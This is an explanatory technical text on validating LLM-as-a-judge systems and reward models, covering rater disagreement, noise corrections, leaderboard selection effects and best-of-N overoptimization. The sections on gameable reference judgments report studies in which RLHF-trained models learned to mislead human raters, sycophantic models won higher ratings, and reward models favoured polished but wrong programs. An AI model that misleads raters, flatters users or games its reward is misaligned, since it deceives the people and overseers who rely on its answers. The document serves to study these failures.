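Even a single rater may find more than one label reasonable but have to choose one. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such cases in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

Suppose 40% of raters think a comment is definitely toxic, 30% think it isn't, and 30% think either label is reasonable. If half of the undecided raters choose "toxic", 55% of the labels are "toxic". The result would be the same if 55% of raters were sure it was toxic and 45% were sure it wasn't. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs to tell these cases apart, because 70% of raters would support removal in the first and only 55% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't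 distinguish the two cases unless raters have instructions for what to do when several labels fit.

The missing number is β, the chance that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". In the first case β is 15/45, or one third, so the share of raters who would accept "toxic" is 0.55 + 0.45β = 0.70. A developer can estimate β by asking some raters to choose a single label and also to mark every label they find reasonable.

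Judges differ in how they resolve such cases. On one task about the fluency of summaries, estimates of β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. In experiments with 11 tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices could give results up to 31% worse than choosing it by the labels that raters find reasonable. On a toxicity task, the best of eight judges ranked seventh by agreement with forced choices.

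These results show how large the problem could be, but they don't establish how large it usually is. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to simulate the other labels people would have accepted, using values of β in the range they had measured for the judges. With only 100 pairs of forced and unrestricted ratings, their proposed solution chose judges almost as well as with complete data. Adding a clearly defined "maybe" option would avoid the problem from the start.

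### Repeated ratings and latent-class models

If each answer has a right label and raters make independent mistakes, a majority vote of three raters reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. Voting doesn't correct an error that all three share, and it removes the minority view where people really disagree. Ratings can show how much of the variation is carelessness only if some raters judge the same answer twice. Lail points out that if each person rates an answer only once, a developer can't separate a rater's own inconsistency from disagreement between raters.

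Latent-class models go further by estimating how reliable the raters are without knowing the right labels. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, works roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each answer's true label.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates from these guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.
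4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

The method assumes that every answer has one true label, that raters do better than chance, and that their mistakes are independent given the true label. If the raters are equally reliable, it needs at least three ratings per answer, because it must estimate three numbers (the share of good answers and the two error rates) and the number of positive votes among N raters provides only N independent frequencies.

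Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the independence assumption by asking each of seven open-weight judges for ten verdicts on each answer. On the balanced part of their benchmark, ten verdicts contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A judge that is wrong about an answer tends to be wrong every time, and the latent-class model treats this consistency as a sign of accuracy. The estimated error rates were too low in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, and the sum of the two rates was typically 31 percentage points too low.

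Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between verdicts, which raises the minimum to five ratings per answer. On the balanced data, the 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate now contained the true value about 90% of the time, whereas the earlier intervals never did. But the new intervals were on average 53 percentage points wide, more than half the possible range. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the model still estimated a combined error rate of about 6% when the true value was 25%.

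Verdicts from different people are probably less alike than ten verdicts from one model, so the method should work better for human raters. But the label it recovers is whatever the raters have in common. If they all overrate long answers, or if the developer adds an extra rater that is an AI judge with the same bias, the method will treat the shared bias as correct.

### Correcting the judge's error rates for rater error

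When the raters' error rates are known, a developer can remove their effect on the judge's measured accuracy. Let W be the judge's verdict and H the rater's, with 1 for pass, and suppose raters pass a share s_H of good answers and a share α_H of bad ones. Choi and colleagues assume that the judge and the rater make independent mistakes once the true label is given. Then

P(W = 1, H = 1) = s_H·a + α_H·b

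P(W = 1, H = 0) = (1 − s_H)·a + (1 − α_H)·b,

where a is the share of all answers that are good and pass the judge, and b is the share that are bad and pass. The four coefficients on the right make up the misclassification matrix, and solving the two equations gives a and b.

Take the judge from the earlier examples, which passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. If half the answers are good and raters flip 10% of the labels, the two probabilities on the left are 0.42 and 0.18. If we treated the raters as correct, we would estimate the judge's sensitivity at 84% and its specificity at 64%. Solving the equations gives a = 0.45 and b = 0.15, which recover the true 90% and 70%.

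The correction can make the accuracy estimate worse if the judge's mistakes aren't independent of the raters'. Suppose raters are wrong about 10% of answers and the judge about 20%. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 74% of answers, and the correction gives (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 80%, the judge's true accuracy. But if the judge repeats half of the raters' mistakes, they agree on 80% of answers, which already matches the judge's true accuracy, and the correction wrongly raises the estimate to 87.5%.

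The developer also has to estimate the raters' error rates, usually from a smaller set of answers that experts have examined more carefully. Choi and colleagues note that a single noisy label per answer isn't enough to determine accuracy, and that collecting more ordinary labels can't remove the uncertainty about the raters. They didn't test the correction on human errors, because their experiments used multiple-choice questions with known answers.

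If experts can examine a random sample, prediction-powered inference is a better way to correct an average. The ordinary ratings replace the judge's scores, and the expert labels serve as the reference. For example, if the true pass rate is 80%, ordinary raters flip 10% of labels, and there are 100 expert labels and unlimited ordinary ratings, the formulas from the section on pass rates give 95% margins of ±5.4 points for PPI++, ±7.3 for the Rogan-Gladen correction and ±7.8 for the expert labels alone. PPI++ also doesn't assume that experts and ordinary raters make independent mistakes, but it does assume the expert labels are correct.

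### How forecasters handle errors in observations

Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, shows that when weather observations contain errors, the usual scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. The same happens with flipped labels. Suppose 95% of a group of answers are correct and raters flip 10% of the labels. A judge that gives each answer a 0.95 probability of being correct has an expected Brier score of 0.129 against these labels, worse than the 0.120 of a judge that gives 0.86. Against the truth, the first judge is better, at 0.048 compared with 0.056. Scores can also improve just because the observations become more accurate, so a company that hires more careful raters may think its judge has improved when only the labels have.

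Ferro's solution is to change the score so that its average over the observation errors equals the score against the truth. For the Brier score with a known flip rate e, the corrected penalties for a stated probability q are

- label 1: [(1 − e)(1 − q)² − e·q²] / (1 − 2e)
- label 0: [(1 − e)q² − e(1 − q)²] / (1 − 2e).

For q = 0.95 and e = 0.1, the penalty is −0.11 if the label is 1 and 1.015 if it is 0. A correct answer gets label 1 nine times out of ten, so its average penalty is 0.9 × (−0.11) + 0.1 × 1.015 = 0.0025, which equals the (1 − 0.95)² that a perfect label would give. Individual penalties can be negative, but their average over many answers is a fair estimate of the average penalty under perfect labels. Ferro applies corrections of this kind to forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing, among other examples.

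Slides from a 2007 workshop at ECMWF, the European weather centre, contrast this approach with adding the observation error to the forecasts before checking them. For a judge, that would mean turning a score of 0.95 into 0.86 and comparing it with the noisy labels. Keeping the raters' errors in the forecast is better for predicting whether the next reviewer will accept an answer, while removing them is better for predicting whether the answer is correct.

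Both approaches require an estimate of how large the observation errors are. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* takes this estimate from gold-standard data or expert opinion. Pocernich's *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment* expresses the errors as the chance that an event happened, given that the observer did or didn't report it. These chances change with the share of good answers even if the raters are just as careful, as they do for a judge's verdicts.

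The assumptions behind these methods are much less secure for human raters than for weather instruments. A better thermometer can show how far the usual one is from the true temperature at an airport, but an answer may have no true helpfulness score, and experts who examine it for longer may simply have different tastes. A reward model also learns directly from people's preferences, including their mistakes, whereas a thermometer and a forecasting model don't learn their errors from each other. The methods therefore suit code and mathematics, where a more careful check can establish whether an answer is right. For helpfulness or style, a developer first has to decide whose judgments the map should predict.

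## When the reference judgments can be gamed

Rater errors do more damage when the answer causes them. A persuasive wrong answer can win a rater's approval, whereas a weather forecast can't change the thermometer reading it is checked against. Unlike a fixed preference for long answers, this error grows as models get better at winning approval, so it tends to be largest among the highest-rated answers.

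### Calibrated to approval, wrong about correctness

Suppose a judge scores equal numbers of plain and persuasive answers.

| Answers | Correct | Judge's raw score | Raters approve | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 0.70 | 65% | 0.65 |
| Persuasive | 50% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.80 |

The raw scores are already calibrated to correctness. A map fitted to the raters' approval replaces them with approval rates, which ranks the worse group higher. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order, so it would give both groups a score of 0.725 and erase the real difference between them.

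Using the new scores improves the Brier score against approval from 0.240 to 0.194 but worsens it against correctness from 0.230 to 0.276, which is worse than always predicting 0.5.

Checks against more ratings don't reveal the problem, as with other errors that raters share. The reliability diagram follows the diagonal, the average residual is zero, and prediction-powered inference correctly estimates the approval rate at 72.5%. But only 60% of the answers are correct.

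### Training on human approval

The best-known experiment on this problem is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained small language models to win approval and then tested whether people could still judge their answers. In one task, 35 people had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after reading a model's choice and its argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. The training signal came from models of human ratings for the passage task, and from a simple automatic test that resembled the raters' own checks for the programming task.

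| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings from the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Passages, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The raters used the full three minutes for passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size for current models.

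A change like this also defeats the correction for rater error in the previous section, which assumes that error rates stay fixed. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones. They then approve 72.5% overall. A developer who still assumes the old false acceptance rate of 41% would estimate that

(0.725 − 0.41) / (0.80 − 0.41) = 81%

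of the answers are correct. That is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected approval rate.

### Persuasion, flattery and haste

Raters don't seem to learn much about an assistant's reliability from its answers alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an assistant and then answered those five again. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The table shows how often the assistants persuaded people.

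| | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

People who label a calibration set rarely learn the correct answer afterwards, so the second row is closer to their situation. Even feedback didn't fully protect people. In the first experiment, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about. The always-wrong assistant persuaded 61% of people on that question, compared with about 40% expected by chance, even though feedback had just exposed four errors in a row. These results show how easily people can be misled, but they don't measure how often an ordinary assistant misleads them, because the researchers had told these assistants to persuade.

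In experiments with 76,977 people in the UK and 17 language models, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the training methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them, raises ratings too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher and trusted the model more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. When a simulated user kept disputing its answers, a version told to put accuracy first ended up with 81.9% correct, and the default version with 59.6%. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, the accuracy-first version scored 3.76 out of 5 for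 satisfaction and the default 4.41.

This doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because accuracy and satisfaction were measured on different tasks and people may have disliked the accurate version's tone. A version told to agree with users at almost any cost got only 8.7% right under pressure, and its ratings didn't differ significantly from the default's. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) similarly found that in most conditions people saw mildly affirming answers as the warmest, and obvious flattery as less warm. Raters may therefore reward mild flattery while resisting obvious flattery.

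Time pressure makes raters easier to satisfy. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that when they were short of time, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of patent examiners, who had fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. If a company asks its raters to work faster, approval may rise even though the answers haven't changed.

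### User ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes in the update weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

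The checks before launch missed the problem, and none of them tested specifically for sycophancy. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The new reward also measured whether users liked the answers, so the user test was likely to favour the same flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response instead.

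### Choosing which model to submit to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models on a public leaderboard using its users' votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test several variants and publish only the best one's score. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

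Picking the highest score selects for luck as well as quality. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores have a standard error of σ, the highest score will be about 2σ too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069 with margins of error of about 21 points. Those margins imply a σ of about 11, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would gain roughly 21 points by chance.

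Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the two copies' margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer can exploit noise by publishing only the higher score. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because σ shrinks as votes accumulate.

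Arena has a stronger case against the paper's simulations, which suggest much larger gains. Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. The paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another.

Arena's current policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants but marks a score as preliminary until the released model has enough fresh votes. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of a variant that voters like for the wrong reasons, because new voters will probably like it for the same reasons.

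Developers can also train on data from the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena points out that an AI judge decides the winners on ArenaHard, so the model might gain less with human voters. Some of the improvement may also be real skill at the kinds of questions Arena users ask, which MMLU wouldn't measure.

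### Using one calibration set too often

A calibration set can become misleading even if every label in it is correct. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a judge's prompt, each of which would agree with people on 80% of answers in the long run. With 200 labels, each measured agreement rate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will appear to agree about 86% of the time, only because it happens to suit these 200 answers.

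The problem gets worse when each step builds on earlier results. For example, suppose 200 judges guess 200 yes/no labels at random. If we reverse the verdicts of every judge that was right less than half the time and then let all the judges vote, the majority will match about 79% of the labels, but it will be right only half the time on new answers.

*Why this happens.* With n labels, choosing whether to reverse a random judge makes it more likely to match a given label than to miss it, by √(2/(πn)) on average. Adding up k such judges gives the majority an apparent accuracy of about

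Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With k = n = 200, this is Φ(0.80), or 79%.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, which lets a developer consult the same labels many times. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer splits the labels into a training set, which is open to inspection, and a holdout set that only a program can read.
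2. The developer asks for a number, such as a judge's accuracy, and the program calculates it on both sets.
3. If the two results are close, the program returns the training result, which reveals very little about the holdout.
4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. Once the budget runs out, the developer needs new labels.

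The noise limits how much the program's replies can depend on any single label. With a budget of B, noise of size σ and n holdout labels, changing one label can change the probability of any set of replies by a factor of at most e^(2B/(σn)). With B = 10 and σ = 0.02, that factor is 1.1 for 10,000 labels but 148 for 200 labels, which offers almost no protection.

The method is therefore poorly suited to calibration sets of a few hundred answers. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) adds that the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. A developer with few labels would do better to set some aside and use them once, after choosing the judge and fitting the map.

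### What the defences cost

One defence is to collect ratings after the outcome is known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the value of advice often depends on what happens when someone acts on it. A user who rates advice immediately has to predict that outcome, and the advice can influence the prediction. Waiting removes the need to predict.

Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant and simulated customers. When they trained the assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. When customers learned whether the product met their needs before rating the assistant, training increased both satisfaction and value. A smaller study with real people also favoured this approach. Its main drawback is delay, and real outcomes depend on much besides the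 advice. Simulated outcomes are available sooner, but a map fitted to them reproduces the simulator's errors.

Wen and colleagues' training on correctness suggests that checkable answers are the safest reference where they exist, but the checks have to be thorough. The programming problems in their study had an average of 34 tests each, while raters in a pilot wrote only two or three per program. A recalibration map fitted to checkable tasks also may not carry over to advice or style.

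Giving people more time and better tools has had mixed results. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people spent about seven minutes per question consulting a model whose answers were 75% correct. Their final answers were 71% correct, so they would have done better to accept the model's. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of teaching-video ratings, experts caught only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI's output.

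An AI judge can help reviewers find problems, but the reviewers' verdicts are then no longer independent of the judge. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers of AI-generated advertisements took a median of 4.1 minutes when they could see AI judges' findings and 2.9 when they couldn't, or about $1.40 and $1.00 per review. The extra time alone didn't explain the difference in what they marked. On one question, reviews done without the findings marked only 35% of scenes even when they lasted at least 4.1 minutes, compared with 65% for the majority of reviewers who saw the findings. The findings may have revealed real problems or simply persuaded the reviewers. To score the judges, the researchers therefore also used labels from people who hadn't seen the judges' output, which is a sensible rule for any calibration set.

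Showing raters the case against an answer seems more promising than warning them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports in its title that labels didn't stop sycophantic AI from influencing people. By contrast, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate between two AI models raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from one model that argued for a single answer didn't help. Debates take longer to read, though, and judgments that are right 57.6% of the time are still a poor reference.

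Hidden or rotating samples make it harder to tune a model or judge to particular questions. But they require a steady supply of new labels, and changing the questions makes scores from different months harder to compare. Neither these samples nor fresh votes on a leaderboard correct the raters' weaknesses.

A second reference of a different kind can expose those weaknesses. As with noisy ratings, a developer can have experts or automatic tests check a random sample of the answers. For the persuasive answers in the first table, 50 accurate checks would typically give an estimate of 50% correct, give or take 14 points, well below the 80% approval rate. Detecting a 5-point gap would take several hundred checks. It makes sense to check more of the answers with high corrected scores, where misleading answers are likely to be concentrated, and to reweight the results when estimating the overall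 average.

The second reference must not share the first one's weakness, so another panel of hurried raters wouldn't help. The developer also has to decide in advance what to do if the two references disagree. In April 2025, OpenAI had a second reference in its expert testers, but it overruled them. It has since committed to blocking a launch over concerns from expert testers even when user tests look good.

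## Picking the best-scoring answer with a recalibrated judge

Many systems use a judge to choose answers as well as to score them. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest judge score. The policy stays fixed, so it can't learn to exploit the judge, but picking the top scorer from many answers still tends to select ones that the judge overrates. This happens even when the reference judgments used to fit the recalibration map are sound.

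Recalibrating with a strictly increasing map keeps the answers in the same order, so best-of-N picks the same answer as before. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested recalibration with five judges, each choosing among four answers to each of about 500 prompts. Isotonic recalibration raised the correlation between judge scores and reference scores by about 23% on average. But recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random choice that a judge achieves, hardly changed, falling by 0.3 percentage points. Recalibration can therefore improve the forecast of how good the chosen answer is, but it usually doesn't lead to a better choice.

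### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the quality of a policy's answers is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The highest of 100 draws from that distribution averages 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally on average, so the top-scoring answer's quality averages only half of that, 1.77.

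The correct map, f(s) = s/2, picks the same answer as the raw score and predicts its quality correctly. The best of the 100 answers has an average quality of 2.51, so the judge's recovery is 1.77 / 2.51 = 71% with or without recalibration. The recovery equals the correlation between score and quality, as it always does when both are normal and no scores tie.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. Publishing only the best of several leaderboard scores exploits the same effect. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand. Halving the judge's scores is one such adjustment.

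A check on ordinary answers can miss the problem. In the example with 100 answers, the raw scores and the qualities both average 0 over all answers, so the average residual is zero. The raw scores would therefore pass Landesberg and Narayan's residual test, although they overstate the winners' quality by 1.77.

With the right map, selection does no further harm.

*Claim.* Suppose the answers to a prompt are independent draws from the policy, and the corrected score f(s) is the average quality of answers to that prompt with score s. Then the best-scoring answer's corrected score is its expected quality.

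*Proof.* Given all N scores, each answer's expected quality depends only on its own score, so it is f(Sᵢ). The scores also determine the winner, apart from random tie-breaking, so the winner's expected quality is f of the winning score.

The map has to be right at very high scores and for the particular prompt, and both conditions are hard to meet.

### Too few labels at the top of the range

When N is 100, half the winners come from the top 0.7% of the judge's scores. A calibration set of 200 randomly chosen answers contains only 1.4 answers from that range on average. The map's value there is mostly extrapolated from lower scores or, with isotonic regression, averaged over the answers in the top group.

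Labeling some winners works better. A developer can run best-of-100 on 100 prompts and have people rate only the winning answers. In the normal example, this would estimate the winners' average quality to within about 0.15. It requires generating 10,000 answers and scoring each with the judge, but only 100 human ratings. The estimate applies only to best-of-100, so a larger N would need new labels.

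### One map for many prompts

A map fitted to answers from many prompts can be calibrated overall and still overrate the winners. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of prompt, whose answers all deserve 4, 6 or 8. The judge's error is −2, 0 or +2 with equal probability. Among all answers with a raw score of s, the average deserved score is 3 + s/2, so this is the correct overall map. If N is large enough that some answer always gets an error of +2, the winners look like this:

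| Deserved score | Winner's raw score | Winner's corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Average: 6 | 8 | 7 |

Recalibration removes only half of the error. Across all answers, a raw score of 8 can come from a good prompt scored accurately or a middling prompt scored too high by chance, but among the answers picked as best, it always comes from a middling prompt scored too high.

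The scores of the losing answers contain the missing information. In this example, the average raw score of all N answers to a prompt is 4, 6 or 8, which is exactly the score those answers deserve. A developer can therefore add this average to the map as a second predictor. Because the average is the same for every answer to the prompt, adding it corrects the forecast without changing which answer is chosen, as long as the forecast still rises with the answer's own score.

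Real judges show the same pattern. The main experiment in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* used GPT-5 to choose among four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. From these figures, a straight line fitted to all the answers would be about twice as steep as one fitted to differences within prompts, so it would predict about twice the winner's true advantage over the other answers.

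The judge's recovery was only 21%, a little below the 27% that the formula for normal distributions predicts. Ties explain at least part of the shortfall. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt.

The choice of test answers can hide this weakness. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the four serious answers. A developer should measure recovery on the kinds of answers the system will choose between.

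### An exact formula for best-of-N

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out when drawing more answers makes the chosen answer worse. Let u be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that score below a given answer, and let Q(u) be the average quality of answers at that point in the ranking. The average quality of the best-of-N winner is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

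When a judge picks the highest-scoring of N answers, an answer at quantile u of the judge's scores wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N answers could win, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1). With N = 1, the winner is equally likely to come from any part of the ranking. With N = 64, it comes from above the 99th percentile about half the time.

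The formula uses only ranks, so V(N) is the same before and after strictly increasing recalibration. The formula also implies that V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. More generally, as N grows, V can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can safely stop at the first N where another answer no longer helps.

Errors in a judge's highest-scoring answers are hard to detect when it chooses from only a few answers. If a judge is wrong only about its top 0.1% of answers, the error affects 1% of choices among 10 answers but 63% of choices among 1,000. A test with 32 answers per prompt therefore can't rule out a decline in the quality of the chosen answers when the judge chooses from more than 32.

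### How the size of the judge's errors matters

Whether Q falls depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose half the answers are correct, and the judge's score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a random error. The next table shows the probability that an answer with a given score is correct, for four kinds of error.

| Judge's score | Normal | Laplace | Heavy-tailed (Student's t) | Normal, twice as wide for wrong answers |
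|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% | under 0.1% |

To reach the same score, a wrong answer needs an error one point larger than a correct answer does. With normal errors, that extra point becomes less likely as the score rises, so an extreme score is strong evidence that the answer is correct. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor for every extra point, the evidence stops getting stronger. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 20 is almost as likely as one of 19, so at extreme scores the probability that the answer is correct falls back towards the overall 50%. For the t distribution in the table, which has three degrees of freedom, the best N is 11.

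In the last column, picking the best-scoring answer is worse than choosing at random. A score of 5 is 4 standard deviations above the average for correct answers but only 2.5 above the average for wrong ones, so nearly all the answers with that score are wrong. This might happen if a judge scores correct answers consistently but occasionally gives a wrong one a very high score.

Gui and colleagues confirmed these patterns in simulations where the judge chose from N answers, with N as high as 512. A more accurate judge delayed the decline in quality but didn't always prevent it. With very heavy-tailed errors, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the loss in quality beyond that point from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. When the errors were largest for bad answers, one judge ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet the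 quality of its choices fell once N exceeded 32.

### Failures in real reward models

Failures were rare in the real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Each prompt had 32 answers from one of four language models, and an automatic check determined whether each answer was correct. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the four highest-scoring answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming.

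| Reward model | Best N on the programming task | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2 | 4.3 |

For four of these reward models, a random answer was better than any the judge chose. The highest-scoring wrong programs tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often included a description of the function, but less often included examples or tests. These are only associations. The effect also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's top four were 13 points more accurate than average for programs by Llama 3 8B, but 13 points less accurate for programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

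A separate test used four other reward models and 256 answers to each mathematics problem. None of the models showed a clear decline in accuracy as N increased when given both the question and the answer. When Tulu-3 8B received only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell 6 points by N = 256. The unusual input format may have caused this drop, since there was no clear decline when the researchers replaced the question with a placeholder.

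These results are reassuring for moderate values of N, but the answers came from older, mostly small models, and all the tasks had checkable answers. They don't show how often judges fail at the top of the range on open-ended writing or advice.

### Limiting the number of answers

Gui and colleagues turned their test into a rule for choosing N:

1. Split the prompts into two halves.
2. On one half, compare the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average accuracy.
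3. If the top four are worse, choose the N between 1 and 32 that gives the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise keep N at 32.
4. Measure the effect on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

The rule raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six problem combinations compared with always using 32 answers. The average gain over all 65 combinations was 0.85 points, because most didn't need a limit.

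The judge's overall ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would clearly help almost as well as the top-four test did, with an AUROC of 0.97 compared with 0.98. All six problem judges ranked programs at about chance level or worse. The main advantage of looking at the top of the ranking is that it shows which values of N are risky.

The rule also needs many labels. The programming data contained about 16,000 checked answers. Automatic tests can check that many, but paying human raters to do it would be expensive. A developer who relies on human raters could instead compare a few hundred winners at two or three values of N.

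### Corrections that change the choice

A correction that uses another predictor besides the judge's score can change which answer wins if that predictor differs between the answers. This is useful when the judge is less reliable about some answers than others, a case that *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) discusses for estimates in general. Suppose quality is standard normal, and the judge's error has a variance of 1 for short answers and 3 for long ones. The correct map divides the scores of short answers by 2 and those of long answers by 4. A long answer with a raw score of 3 then gets 0.75 and a short one with a raw score of 2 gets 1, so the short answer wins.

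The benefit in practice may be small. In the test of five judges in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, adding length to the map raised recovery by 2.6 points on average. The share of pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points, but this measure leaves out ties. Adding length broke many ties, so the measure then counted difficult pairs it had previously left out. A random choice between two tied answers is right half the time, so the gain in recovery suggests that length did slightly better than chance.

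Isotonic regression can change which answer is picked by giving several answers the same score. Breaking these ties by raw score restores the original choice, which is usually sensible. But if quality falls at the top of the raw-score range, the tied answers include both overrated ones and some better ones with slightly lower raw scores, and picking among them at random is better than picking the highest raw score. The developer needs labels from the top of the range to know which situation applies.

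With enough of those labels, the developer can fit a curve that can fall as the judge's score rises, then pick the answer with the highest corrected score. For the judge in the last column of the earlier table, this would favour an answer scored 2 over one scored 5.

Having the judge score each answer several times and averaging the scores can also break ties, and it requires no labels. In a test with 500 prompts, averaging five scores reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. The share of correct choices rose from 48.4% to 51.4%.

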